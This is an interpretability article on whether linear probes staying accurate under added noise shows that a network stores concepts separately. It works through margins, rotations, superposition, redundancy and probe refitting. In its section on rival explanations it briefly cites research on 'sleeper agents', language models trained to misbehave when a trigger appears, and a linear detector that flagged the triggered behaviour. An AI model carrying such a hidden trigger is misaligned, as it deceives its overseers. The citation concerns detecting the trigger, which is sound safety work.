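# Noise robustness of linear probes as evidence for disentangled representations in neural networks

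## Probes, noise and the claim to be tested

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries a given piece of information, such as whether a sentence is positive or where an object is in a picture. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute and how. Some researchers also add random noise to the internal activity and, if the probe still works, conclude that the network stores the information separately from other information. Probing research, the literature on disentangled and modular networks, and theoretical neuroscience are all relevant to whether that conclusion holds, but "separately" has different meanings across these fields.

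### Activations, concepts and probes

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation for the input. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so we can describe activations using directions, angles and distances. A concept is a property of the input that a researcher tries to read from activations, such as the sentiment of a review or the tense of a verb. The researcher chooses the concept and labels the data for it, but the concept may not correspond to anything in the network.

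Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The method has changed little since. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and collects the activation h at one layer. A probe with weights W and bias b then outputs softmax(Wh + b), which turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a concept with two values, the probe reduces to one weight vector w and predicts the value from the sign of w·h + b. The points where that sum is zero form the decision boundary, and an activation's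 distance from the boundary is its margin. For a continuous concept such as position, linear regression replaces the classifier.

The main score for a probe is its decodability, meaning how well it predicts the concept on held-out data. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, so the error falls because later layers represent the category in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

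In the same work, probes on the untrained, randomly initialised layers of a small network for handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2%. A probe score therefore needs a random-initialisation baseline, which is the score of the same probe fitted to an untrained network of the same architecture.

Even a score well above that baseline supports only a limited claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two small language models, the features that cause the probe's score are largely different from those that drive the generated text. A low score also does not show that information is absent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite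 a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

### Three levels of disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each concept can vary without changing how the others are encoded. Claims of disentanglement differ mostly in what counts as an encoding, which this definition doesn't specify. A simple example has two concepts, sentiment with value a and tense with value b, and a layer with only two neurons.

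At the strictest level of disentanglement, each concept has its own neurons. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study this level in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, where they ask why individual neurons sometimes encode a single meaningful variable and sometimes entangle many.

A weaker claim is that each concept has its own direction, orthogonal to the others. Rotating the first layout by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts but keeps the sentiment and tense directions orthogonal. Neurons that respond to several concepts are called polysemantic, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation alone can produce them.

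The weakest claim is that some linear map can separate the two concepts. This can be true even if their directions are only 10 degrees apart, because a probe can recover sentiment exactly if it subtracts the contribution of tense.

| Level claimed | Activation of the two neurons | Probe weights that recover a |
|---|---|---|
| Own neurons | (a, b) | (1, 0) |
| Orthogonal directions | ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
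| Separable directions, 10° apart | (a + 0.98b, 0.17b) | (1, −5.67) |

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) formalizes the same three levels as a hierarchy in which each level includes the stricter ones.

The level worth claiming depends partly on the layer. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the individual neurons have a special status, which Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its layers read from and add to, has no such operation, so a claim about single neurons there means little. Orthogonality between two probes is weak evidence that training made them orthogonal because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

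### Modular, decoupled and superposed

Disentanglement concerns how a layer encodes concepts, whereas modularity concerns how a network organizes its computations. A network is modular if different computations use separable parts, so that it is possible to disrupt one computation without disrupting another. The classic evidence is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function A but not function B, and removing part B does the reverse. Saha and colleagues stress that a network can spread two computations over every neuron and still keep them separable, but that a distributed code may also have no separable parts.

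A clean encoding does not guarantee independent control either. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and extracted features from two language models. Most features were sensitive to only one concept by standard disentanglement scores, but steering a single feature (pushing the activations along it) often shifted several concepts.

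The word "decoupled" is used for two unrelated ideas. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019), it means using different parts of a network for different inputs: a small control module selects a subset of filters for each image. In *Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), it means treating a vector's length and direction separately. The paper starts from the identity w·x = ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ and replaces the product with one function of the lengths and another of the angle θ. A network can be decoupled in this second way and still mix all its concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes on language models perform almost as well when every activation has the same length. This shows that concepts are encoded in direction, but not whether two concepts have separate directions.

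In superposition, a network stores more concepts than its representation has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks. The overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one concept also picks up every overlapping concept that is active on the same input. Interference is small if few concepts are active at once, and a nonlinear decoder can suppress much of it, more than a linear probe can. Shi and colleagues show that, in the extreme case of two rarely active concepts in a single dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. How far trained language models rely on superposition is still unsettled, and Barez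 and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis.

### The inference

With these terms, the argument from noise to separate storage runs as follows.

1. A linear probe predicts concept A accurately on held-out activations.
2. The researcher adds isotropic noise to the activations, meaning random noise with the same variance in every direction, and raises its strength step by step.
3. Accuracy under noise, which is probe accuracy as a function of that strength, stays high.
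4. A code that mixed A with other concepts would have lost accuracy.
5. Therefore the network stores A apart from other concepts.

The first three steps are measurements, and none of them involves a second concept. Everything about separateness enters at step 4.

Published arguments of this kind often use label noise instead. *CCAR* (2026), which proposes a training method, treats linear separability as a requirement for disentangled representations. As support, it reports that a linear probe kept 73.18% accuracy under 90% label noise, compared with 61.28% for the baseline. This result is only loosely relevant to the inference, because label noise corrupts the labels in the data and leaves the activations alone.

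The intuition behind step 4 is that a mixed code relies on delicate cancellations. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) give an example in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. In a modular network, the first output depends only on the first input. A mixed network may compute the same output while also adding contributions from the other inputs that sum to zero, but noise makes this cancellation inexact.

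The probe multiplies the standard deviation of isotropic noise in the neurons by the length of its weight vector. In the two-neuron example, that length is 1 for the first two layouts in the table and about 5.8 for the third. If a is either +1 or −1 and the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe is almost always right in the first two layouts and right about 81% of the time in the third.

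There is also some empirical support. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found that input noise in a model of prefrontal cortex reduced the number of units selective for combinations of variables faster than the number selective for one variable. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) found that networks split into expert parts tolerated input noise better than ordinary networks, on synthetic data with a perfectly modular structure and with every input sent to the correct expert. But this result shows that networks with separate parts were more robust, while the inference requires that robustness be evidence of separate parts.

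The intuition also fails for some kinds of mixing. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared neurons that respond to one feature, such as "red", with neurons that respond to a combination, such as "red square". They measured the squared distance between the two most similar stimuli, relative to the total energy of the response. This ratio equals 2O/K, where K is the number of features and O is the number that each neuron combines. With two features, mixing doubles the ratio, and the mixed code makes fewer errors.

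Their result concerns an optimal decoder that has to identify the whole stimulus, which is harder than a probe's task. With four stimuli (two shapes, two colours), a linear probe that reads only colour has the same margin in both codes at equal energy. Isotropic noise would therefore give the same accuracy whether or not colour has dedicated neurons.

### Rival explanations

A probe can stay accurate under noise for reasons that have little to do with separate storage. The simplest is that the signal is strong. If the two values of a concept lie far apart, moderate noise will carry few activations across the boundary, however the network stores everything else. Barez and colleagues describe a likely example in "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A simple linear detector identified the triggered behaviour with a score above 99% (50% is chance), and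 the researchers who built it attributed this to clusters so far apart that they stay separable along many directions.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If n neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their sum has n times the signal but only √n times the noise. Each of those neurons may also carry other concepts. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so this kind of redundancy may occur in the networks that people most often probe.

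High dimensionality raises two separate problems. First, a wide layer makes linear decoding easy regardless of what the network has learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a random nonlinear map and an untrained network. At a width of about 100 neurons, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly, although in wide versions of the network the variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the activations. Second, high dimensionality spreads noise across many directions. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, an isotropic noise vector as long as the activation typically has a component along the probe's direction that is only 1/64 of that length, so even noise this large may barely affect the readout.

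The last rival explanation applies when noise is added at an earlier layer than the one being probed. The layers in between may suppress the noise before it reaches the probe, and Qian and colleagues assume such damping in their derivation. High probe accuracy may then reflect the computation between the two layers rather than how the probed layer arranges its concepts.

Whether robustness to noise is evidence of disentanglement therefore depends on the level claimed. Isotropic noise cannot show that attributes occupy separate neurons, because it is unchanged by rotation, so an optimally fitted probe scores the same in the first two rows of the table. It gives some evidence of orthogonal directions, since strong overlap lowers accuracy, but a strong or redundant signal can hide the loss. Noise is hardly needed to show that directions are merely separable, because probes can show this on clean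 activations by reading A at every value of B and B at every value of A. That check requires labels for the nuisance B, a second attribute on which the score for A should not depend. A claim of modularity also needs an intervention, because probe scores, with or without noise, do not show what happens to one computation when another breaks down.

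## What accuracy under noise measures

When a researcher adds isotropic Gaussian noise to activations and keeps the linear probe fixed, the probe's accuracy depends only on the margins of the clean activations and the strength of the noise. A margin is large if the network encodes the concept strongly and the probe's direction lines up with that encoding. Overlap with other concepts or a weak signal can shrink the margin, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

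### From margin to accuracy

If a probe for a two-valued concept has a weight vector w of length 1, the absolute value of its score, w·h plus the bias, equals the margin of the activation h. Multiplying the score by the correct value, +1 or −1, gives a signed margin m, which is positive when the probe is right.

Now add a noise vector e whose components are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The score shifts by w·e. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, and here its variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is s². The probe is therefore right whenever m + sz is positive, where z is a standard normal variable. The probability of that is

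P(correct) = Φ(m/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a weight vector of any other length, divide the score by that length first.

A margin of 0.5s gives an accuracy of 0.691, a margin of s gives 0.841, and a margin of 2s gives 0.977. The formula does not include the number of neurons or any second concept.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation to calculate the distance to the boundary from an error rate. If a linear classifier errs 1% of the time at s = 0.1, its boundary is 0.23 away. They also tested the relation on entire image-classification networks, whose boundaries are curved, by adding noise to the pixels. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced 1% errors and searched for the nearest misclassified image. For most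 images, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction, so the formula gives a reasonable first estimate even when noise passes through further layers before the decision.

*When predict can also explain* (2024) uses an error formula of the same form for a classifier that compares each activation with the average of each class. The classifier's error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio.

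Over a held-out dataset, accuracy under noise is the average of Φ(m/s) across activations. When s is small, noise is likely to flip the classification only of activations near the boundary, so accuracy depends on the margins closest to zero. When s is large, Φ(m/s) is approximately 1/2 + m/(s√(2π)), so accuracy depends on the average margin. Accuracy can also rise with noise, because misclassified activations have negative margins and noise raises their chance of being classified correctly towards one half. For example, if 90% of activations have a margin of 10 and the other 10% have a margin of −0.1, clean accuracy is 0.90 and accuracy at s = 1 is about 0.95.

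The clean activations and the probe therefore determine this curve, and a few lines of code can compute it from the margins without adding any noise. The experiment yields new information only if it departs from the assumptions, for instance if the researcher refits the probe on noisy data or injects the noise at an earlier layer. Noise that is not isotropic changes only the denominator. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the effect then depends on the spread of the noise along w.

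Margins carry information that clean accuracy lacks. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) notes that researchers often call the layer with the highest probe accuracy "good" without defining the word, and proposes defining it by the margin. A larger margin makes the probe's estimate of the mutual information between the layer and the label more accurate.

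A simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues shows how much two equally decodable layers can differ. They trained the same network with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to recover two hidden variables. A linear readout recovered the variables perfectly both times (R² = 1.000), but the variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations with weight decay and 78% without it. They attribute this difference to the penalty, which discourages the large readout weights needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance. Large readout weights also amplify noise, so accuracy under noise can distinguish layers that are equally decodable without noise.

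But the margin also depends on the units of the layer. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it raises a margin of 0.5 to 5 and accuracy at s = 1 from 0.691 to practically 1. A noise level is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues more generally that applying a random linear transformation to word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow does not affect the network. Most such transformations other than rotations change accuracy under noise.

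### Why rotation changes nothing

Let R be a rotation matrix, which means that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every activation h with Rh and the probe w with Rw, and keep the bias. The new score is

(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h,

so every activation keeps its margin. Fresh isotropic noise e now shifts the score by (Rw)·e. This shift is normal with variance s² times the squared length of Rw, and rotation preserves length, so the variance is still s². Both m and s are unchanged for every activation at every noise level, and so is Φ(m/s).

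The 45-degree rotation of the sentiment and tense neurons is one instance, and the proof covers any number of concepts. If four concepts with values a, b, c and d have a neuron each, a rotation (possibly with a reflection, for which the proof is the same) can turn the activation (a, b, c, d) into

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

Every neuron now responds to every concept. A probe with weights (½, ½, ½, ½) still recovers *a* exactly, and its weight vector still has length 1, so it is as accurate under isotropic noise as a probe that reads a dedicated neuron.

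Refitting the probe after the rotation does not reveal the difference if the fitted probe just rotates with the data. This is true of the difference-of-means probe, whose weight vector points from the average activation of one class to that of the other. It is also true of logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w, because rotating the data and w together changes neither the scores nor the penalty. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights does depend on the axes, because it favours probes that use few neurons.

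Other common measures have the same limitation. A standard summary in neuroscience is a table of distances between the response patterns to different stimuli, and *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) points out that rotating the patterns does not change this table either.

Language models do have some of the structure that such measures miss. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual neurons matter in 12 language models. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after rotation, a small gap, but the original neurons had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs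 of models compared. Single neurons also matched recordings from the human language network better than rotated axes did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another.

The original axes fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find, so the neurons in these models are neither arbitrary nor cleanly aligned with concepts. Claims about neurons require a method that depends on the axes, as this one does.

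### A mixed code that scores higher

Rotation rules out conclusions about neurons but leaves orthogonal directions open. Consider a target concept T and a nuisance N, independent of each other and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network encodes them as

activation = aTu + bNv,

where u and v are directions of length 1, and a and b are the amplitudes of the two concepts. The noise has s = 1, and no bias is necessary.

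In code A, u and v are orthogonal and a = 1. The best probe for T is w = u. It does not respond to N, its margin is 1 for every activation, and its accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.841.

In code B, u and v have a cosine of 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a = b = 3. The two concepts overlap heavily. One way to read T is to choose the probe that ignores N, by taking w perpendicular to v:

w = (u − 0.8v)/0.6.

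This probe responds to u with strength w·u = (1 − 0.64)/0.6 = 0.6. It loses the other 40% of the amplitude because it ignores N. The margin is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the accuracy is Φ(1.8) = 0.964.

Since T and N are independent, N averages out of both class means, and the difference-of-means probe's weight vector w points along u. Its score is 3T + 2.4N. The margin is 5.4 when N agrees with T and 0.6 when they disagree, so the accuracy is the average of Φ(5.4) and Φ(0.6), about 0.863. Flipping T moves the score by 6, and flipping N moves it by 4.8, or 0.8 times as far. This probe is therefore more accurate under noise than the probe in code A, even though it responds to the wrong concept, N, almost as much as to T and the code A probe does not respond to the wrong concept at all.

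Under noise, both probes in code B score higher than the one in code A, although all three are perfect on clean activations. Refitting the probe on noisy activations would not reverse the order. The most accurate linear probe for code B at this noise level scores about 0.975, and its output depends slightly on N.

The ranking also depends on the noise level:

| Noise s | Code A | Code B, probe that ignores N | Code B, difference of means |
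|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.816 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.736 |

At s = 0.5 the difference-of-means probe has the lowest accuracy in the row, because its smallest margin, 0.6, is lower than the other probes' smallest margins. At s = 4 it has the highest, because accuracy under heavy noise depends mainly on the average margin, which is 3 for this probe and 1.8 for the one that ignores N. In this set-up, a difference-of-means probe's average margin equals the amplitude a, whatever the angle between u and v. Its accuracy under heavy noise therefore depends on how strong the concept is and hardly at all on overlap. Someone who tests only under heavy noise could conclude that the more contaminated probe has found the cleaner representation.

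Code B's advantage depends on its larger amplitude. With a = b = 1 and the same cosine of 0.8, its accuracy falls to 0.726 for the probe that ignores N and 0.772 for the difference of means, both below code A's 0.841. The orthogonal code is therefore better at equal amplitude, and the intuition behind the inference is correct in that case. But training determines the amplitudes, so they need not be equal. For a probe that ignores N, code B overtakes code A when a exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

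Scaling the noise to the length of the activations does not solve this either. The mean squared length of an activation is a² + b² in both codes, which is 18 in code B. Code A has the same mean squared length if its nuisance amplitude is √17, about 4.1. Its accuracy for T is still 0.841 because the probe does not respond to N, so the mixed code, B, still scores higher.

### Redundancy and dimension

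Amplitude often comes from redundancy. If one neuron carries a concept with amplitude 1 and the noise has s = 2, accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 0.691. With sixteen copies of the neuron, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.5 to 2, and accuracy rises to Φ(2) = 0.977. Together, the sixteen neurons form a single direction along which the concept has amplitude 4.

Trained networks contain this redundancy. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) took image classifiers with a wide last hidden layer, kept a random subset of its neurons and removed the rest without retraining. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about 100 of the layer's 512 neurons were enough to classify almost all of the training images correctly. As the subset grew further, its test error approached that of a large ensemble of networks. The gap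 shrank as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, the rate at which averaging reduces the error of independent measurements. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer from the subset almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated.

The layer therefore behaves like about five copies of one representation, which Doimo and colleagues call clones. Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay and for long enough to reach zero training error. If each neuron responds as strongly as it would in a narrower layer, five clones multiply the margin by √5, or about 2.2. A wide network can then be more robust to noise than a narrow one even if concepts are arranged the same way in both. Cloning also does not reveal how the concepts are arranged. If each class had about 50 dedicated neurons, a random subset of 100 would include about ten for every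 class, and it could work as well as a subset of fully mixed neurons.

The formula also shows that in a wide layer, noise as long as the activation itself can have little effect on a probe's accuracy. If both have length 100 and the layer has 4,096 neurons, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.56 along the probe's direction. A concept with a margin of 5 then has an accuracy of Φ(3.2) = 0.999, although it contributes only a quarter of one percent of the activation's squared length. In a layer with 16 neurons, noise of the same length has a standard deviation of 25 along the probe's direction, and the accuracy for the same margin falls to 0.579.

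Researchers who compare layers of different widths therefore have to state whether they match the noise by total length or by standard deviation per neuron. With equal total length, the wider layer has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of widths, regardless of what the layers encode.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbance

For a linear probe, the shortest disturbance that changes the prediction has length m and points straight at the boundary. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along w, so a disturbance in a random direction must be about √d times longer, or m√d, to reach the boundary.

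Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this for linear classifiers, and also for a case between the two extremes. If an adversary can choose the worst disturbance within a random subspace of q dimensions, the disturbance must be about √(d/q) times the margin to change the classification. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, this is about ten times the margin.

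They tested the prediction on four image classifiers, including two large ImageNet networks. For each of 1,000 images per classifier, they searched random subspaces for the smallest change that altered the label. The average length of these changes was within 10% of the prediction, even for subspaces with a hundredth of the input's dimensions. The boundaries of these networks are evidently flat enough near real images for linear reasoning to apply.

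In a layer with 4,096 neurons, random noise typically has to be about 64 times as long as a worst-case disturbance to shift a linear probe's output by the same amount. The probe with a margin of 5 in the earlier example is almost always right under random noise of length 100, but a disturbance of length 5 pointed straight at the decision boundary is enough to make it fail.

Other concepts disturb a probe in particular directions, which can lie anywhere between these extremes. In code B, flipping N moves the activation by 6 along v and changes the difference-of-means score by 4.8. A random vector of length 6 in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the score by about 0.09, roughly fifty times less, because isotropic noise puts almost no weight on the direction that corresponds to N. Measuring how a probe responds to a nuisance therefore requires varying the nuisance itself.

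### Interference as lost margin

The inference from noise robustness to disentanglement is strongest when many concepts overlap slightly, as in superposition. Shi and colleagues split the output of a linear readout into three parts: the signal from the concept itself, cross-talk from other concepts, and noise. Separateness concerns the cross-talk. A noise test varies the noise, but its result can still depend on cross-talk, because cross-talk leaves less margin to absorb noise.

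*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a sum of concept vectors scaled by the concepts' values, from linear access, in which a linear probe can recover each value. Interference depends on the inner product between the probe for one concept and the vector of another, so the concept vectors need not be orthogonal, as with sentiment and tense at 10 degrees.

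Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which the concept vectors all point in nearly the same direction but the probes still recover every value to within a small error. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large shared vector to all the concept vectors, and add a different one to all the probes. Clean decodability would be high for every concept, but noise would greatly reduce accuracy. If the concept vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.9, each has a length of about 3.2, but the margin is only about 0.32. At s = 0.5, accuracy is about 0.74, whereas a code with the same amplitude and orthogonal directions would be almost perfectly accurate.

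More ordinary superposition costs much less. Take a layer with 1,024 dimensions, in which the target concept has amplitude 1 and 100 other concepts are active at the same time, also with amplitude 1. Their directions are random, and so are the signs of their values. The probe points along the target's direction. The inner product of two random directions of length 1 has a variance of 1/1,024, so 100 concepts together add interference with a variance of 100/1,024, or about 0.098. The sum of so many small contributions is close to normal, and it acts like extra noise. With s = 0.5, accuracy without interference is Φ(1/0.5) = 0.977. With interference it is

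Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.098)) = 0.955.

Interference lowers accuracy under noise, as the inference requires. The effect is much less visible on clean activations, where the same interference leaves an accuracy of 0.999. The strongest argument for adding noise is that a moderate amount reveals a weakness that a clean test hides.

However, the interference lowers accuracy only slightly. The drop is largest at about the noise level in this example, where it is just over two percentage points. At s = 2 it is only 0.2 points, because the added noise is much larger than the interference. The network can also easily offset the drop by raising the amplitude of every concept by 28%. The interference grows in proportion, but the added noise does not, so accuracy returns to 0.977. A researcher who sees 0.977 therefore cannot tell whether a layer has no interference or has 100 interfering concepts and slightly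 larger activations.

The calculation also relies on random signs, which make most of the interference cancel. The typical overlap between two directions is about 1/32. If the contributions of all 100 concepts had the same sign, they would add up to more than twice the signal, and the probe would fail even without noise. Garg and colleagues study this worst case, asking how many dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to recover every concept whichever k concepts are active. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer grows as k², whereas nonlinear decoders need only about k. The lower bound for linear probes also holds for yes-or-no concepts. For k = 100, k² is 10,000, roughly ten times the width of the layer in the example. Average accuracy can therefore be high even if the probe would fail on some combinations of concepts, and random noise is unlikely to reveal which.

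The inference becomes sound if the researcher knows the amplitude. If a probe does not respond to a second concept, and its margin equals the full amplitude of its own concept, then the probe must point along its own concept's vector. That vector is therefore orthogonal to the second concept's vector. Garg and colleagues prove a general version, which limits the overlap between concepts when the concept vectors and probes have length at most γ. If γ is 1 and the probes are exact, the concept vectors must be orthogonal. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows, and a γ of 1.1 already permits a cosine of 0.56.

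In code B, the amplitude, defined as half the distance between the two class means, is 3, and the probe that ignores N has a margin of 1.8. The ratio of margin to amplitude, 0.6, is the sine of the angle between the two concepts, so it measures their overlap directly. But a researcher can compute this ratio from clean activations, without adding noise, and needs labels for N to construct the probe.

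A broader theory also counts separation as one factor among several. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived the average error of a readout of the difference-of-means type over many tasks that depend on the same underlying variables. Under their assumptions the error depends on four quantities:

- how strongly the activity varies with the variables overall
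- how far different variables have orthogonal directions with equal variance
- how far the noise avoids those directions
- how many dimensions the activity occupies.

Error falls as any of the four quantities rises. The theory predicted the measured error well in small trained networks and in recordings from macaque visual cortex.

Two of their results support the inference. The first and last quantities stop mattering as the number of training examples grows, which leaves separation between variables and separation from noise. And the representation with the lowest average error gives each variable its own orthogonal direction. But these results concern the average over all the tasks that the variables could define, while most probing studies test one concept. A single concept can have a large margin in a representation that would do badly on the rest. Even good average performance may occur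 because the noise happens to avoid the directions that encode the variables. Isotropic noise removes this ambiguity because it is equally strong in every direction, but the signal strength still has to be measured separately.

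## Fitting the probe and choosing baselines

A noise test can either keep the probe trained on clean activations or train a new one at each noise level. It also needs baselines, because high accuracy under noise means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of probes trained on an untrained network's activations or on arbitrary labels.

### Keeping the probe or refitting it

Suppose a concept has two values and the activations for each value follow a normal distribution. The two classes have average vectors g and −g and share a covariance matrix C, which describes how activations spread around their average. A probe with weights w is then right with probability Φ(w·g/√(wᵀCw)), where the fraction is the average score divided by its standard deviation. Adding isotropic noise with standard deviation s replaces C with C + s²I, where I is the identity matrix.

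On clean activations the most accurate weights are w = C⁻¹g, a solution called linear discriminant analysis. A researcher who keeps these weights at every noise level measures

fixed: Φ( gᵀC⁻¹g / √(gᵀC⁻¹g + s²‖C⁻¹g‖²) ).

A researcher who refits the probe to the noisy activations obtains the weights (C + s²I)⁻¹g and measures

refitted: Φ( √(gᵀ(C + s²I)⁻¹g) ).

The refitted probe is never less accurate, because its weights are the best available at that noise level.

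The difference can be large. In an example with two neurons, C = diag(1, 0.01) and g = (1, 0.5), neuron 1 has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Neuron 2 has class averages of only ±0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so it separates the classes much better. The clean-trained probe has weights (1, 50) and almost never makes a mistake on clean data. Noise with s = 1 raises the standard deviation of neuron 2 tenfold and that of neuron 1 by only 41%. The best weights are now (0.5, 0.495), but the clean-trained probe still relies almost entirely on neuron 2.

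| Noise s | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At s = 1 the fixed probe has lost 30 points, 19 because noise destroyed information and 11 because the probe's weights no longer suit the data. Reading neuron 1 alone would give 0.76, better than the fixed probe. A large drop in the fixed probe's performance may therefore show only that it relied on a direction with little variance.

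The example also bears on separateness if the spread of neuron 1 comes from a nuisance. Neuron 2 then carries the concept with almost none of the nuisance, yet the clean-trained probe, which reads neuron 2, fails under noise. The refitted probe performs better because it gives weight to the contaminated neuron. A change of one standard deviation in the nuisance moves the refitted probe's score two thirds as far as the concept does, compared with 4% for the clean-trained probe. As noise grows, the refitted weights approach the direction of g, so the refitted probe approaches the difference-of-means probe regardless of how the nuisance affects that direction.

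Penalizing the weights has much the same effect as refitting the probe on noisy activations. For a probe trained with squared error, noise of variance s² in the training activations adds s²‖w‖² to the average loss, which is the ridge regression penalty. A penalty of α on a loss summed over n examples corresponds to noise with variance α/n. Two researchers who both train their probes only on clean activations can therefore get different noise curves from the same layer if one uses a stronger penalty.

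In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fits the probe on clean data without a weight penalty and does not refit it under noise. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses two directions for each concept. It uses the plain difference of means to trace what feeds the probe, and a version corrected by the within-class covariance to measure accuracy. The correction is computed within the 200 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that capture most of the variance, which excludes the low-variance directions that noise swamps first. The accuracy of the corrected direction does not show how the plain one would respond to noise.

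Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they ask whether fluctuations shared between neurons harm a population code. *Functional Clustering Drives Encoding Improvement in a Developing Brain Network* separates how much information the activity contains from what a decoder must know about the noise to extract it. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* compares recordings with versions shuffled so that the fluctuations no longer coincide. On average, shuffling produced a 44% improvement in a readout that simply pools the neurons, but had no systematic effect on one optimised for each dataset.

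A fixed probe is appropriate when the claim is about that particular probe, for instance one that will be used to monitor a model. Claims about what information the layer still contains require refitting the probe on noisy activations. Refitting needs separately sampled noise for training and testing. If examples are scarce, it also needs several noisy copies of each training activation, because noise fills every dimension and makes overfitting easier. Plotting results for both probes takes little extra work, and the gap between the curves shows how much of the drop in performance comes from the fixed probe's weights.

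### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task the probe's selectivity.

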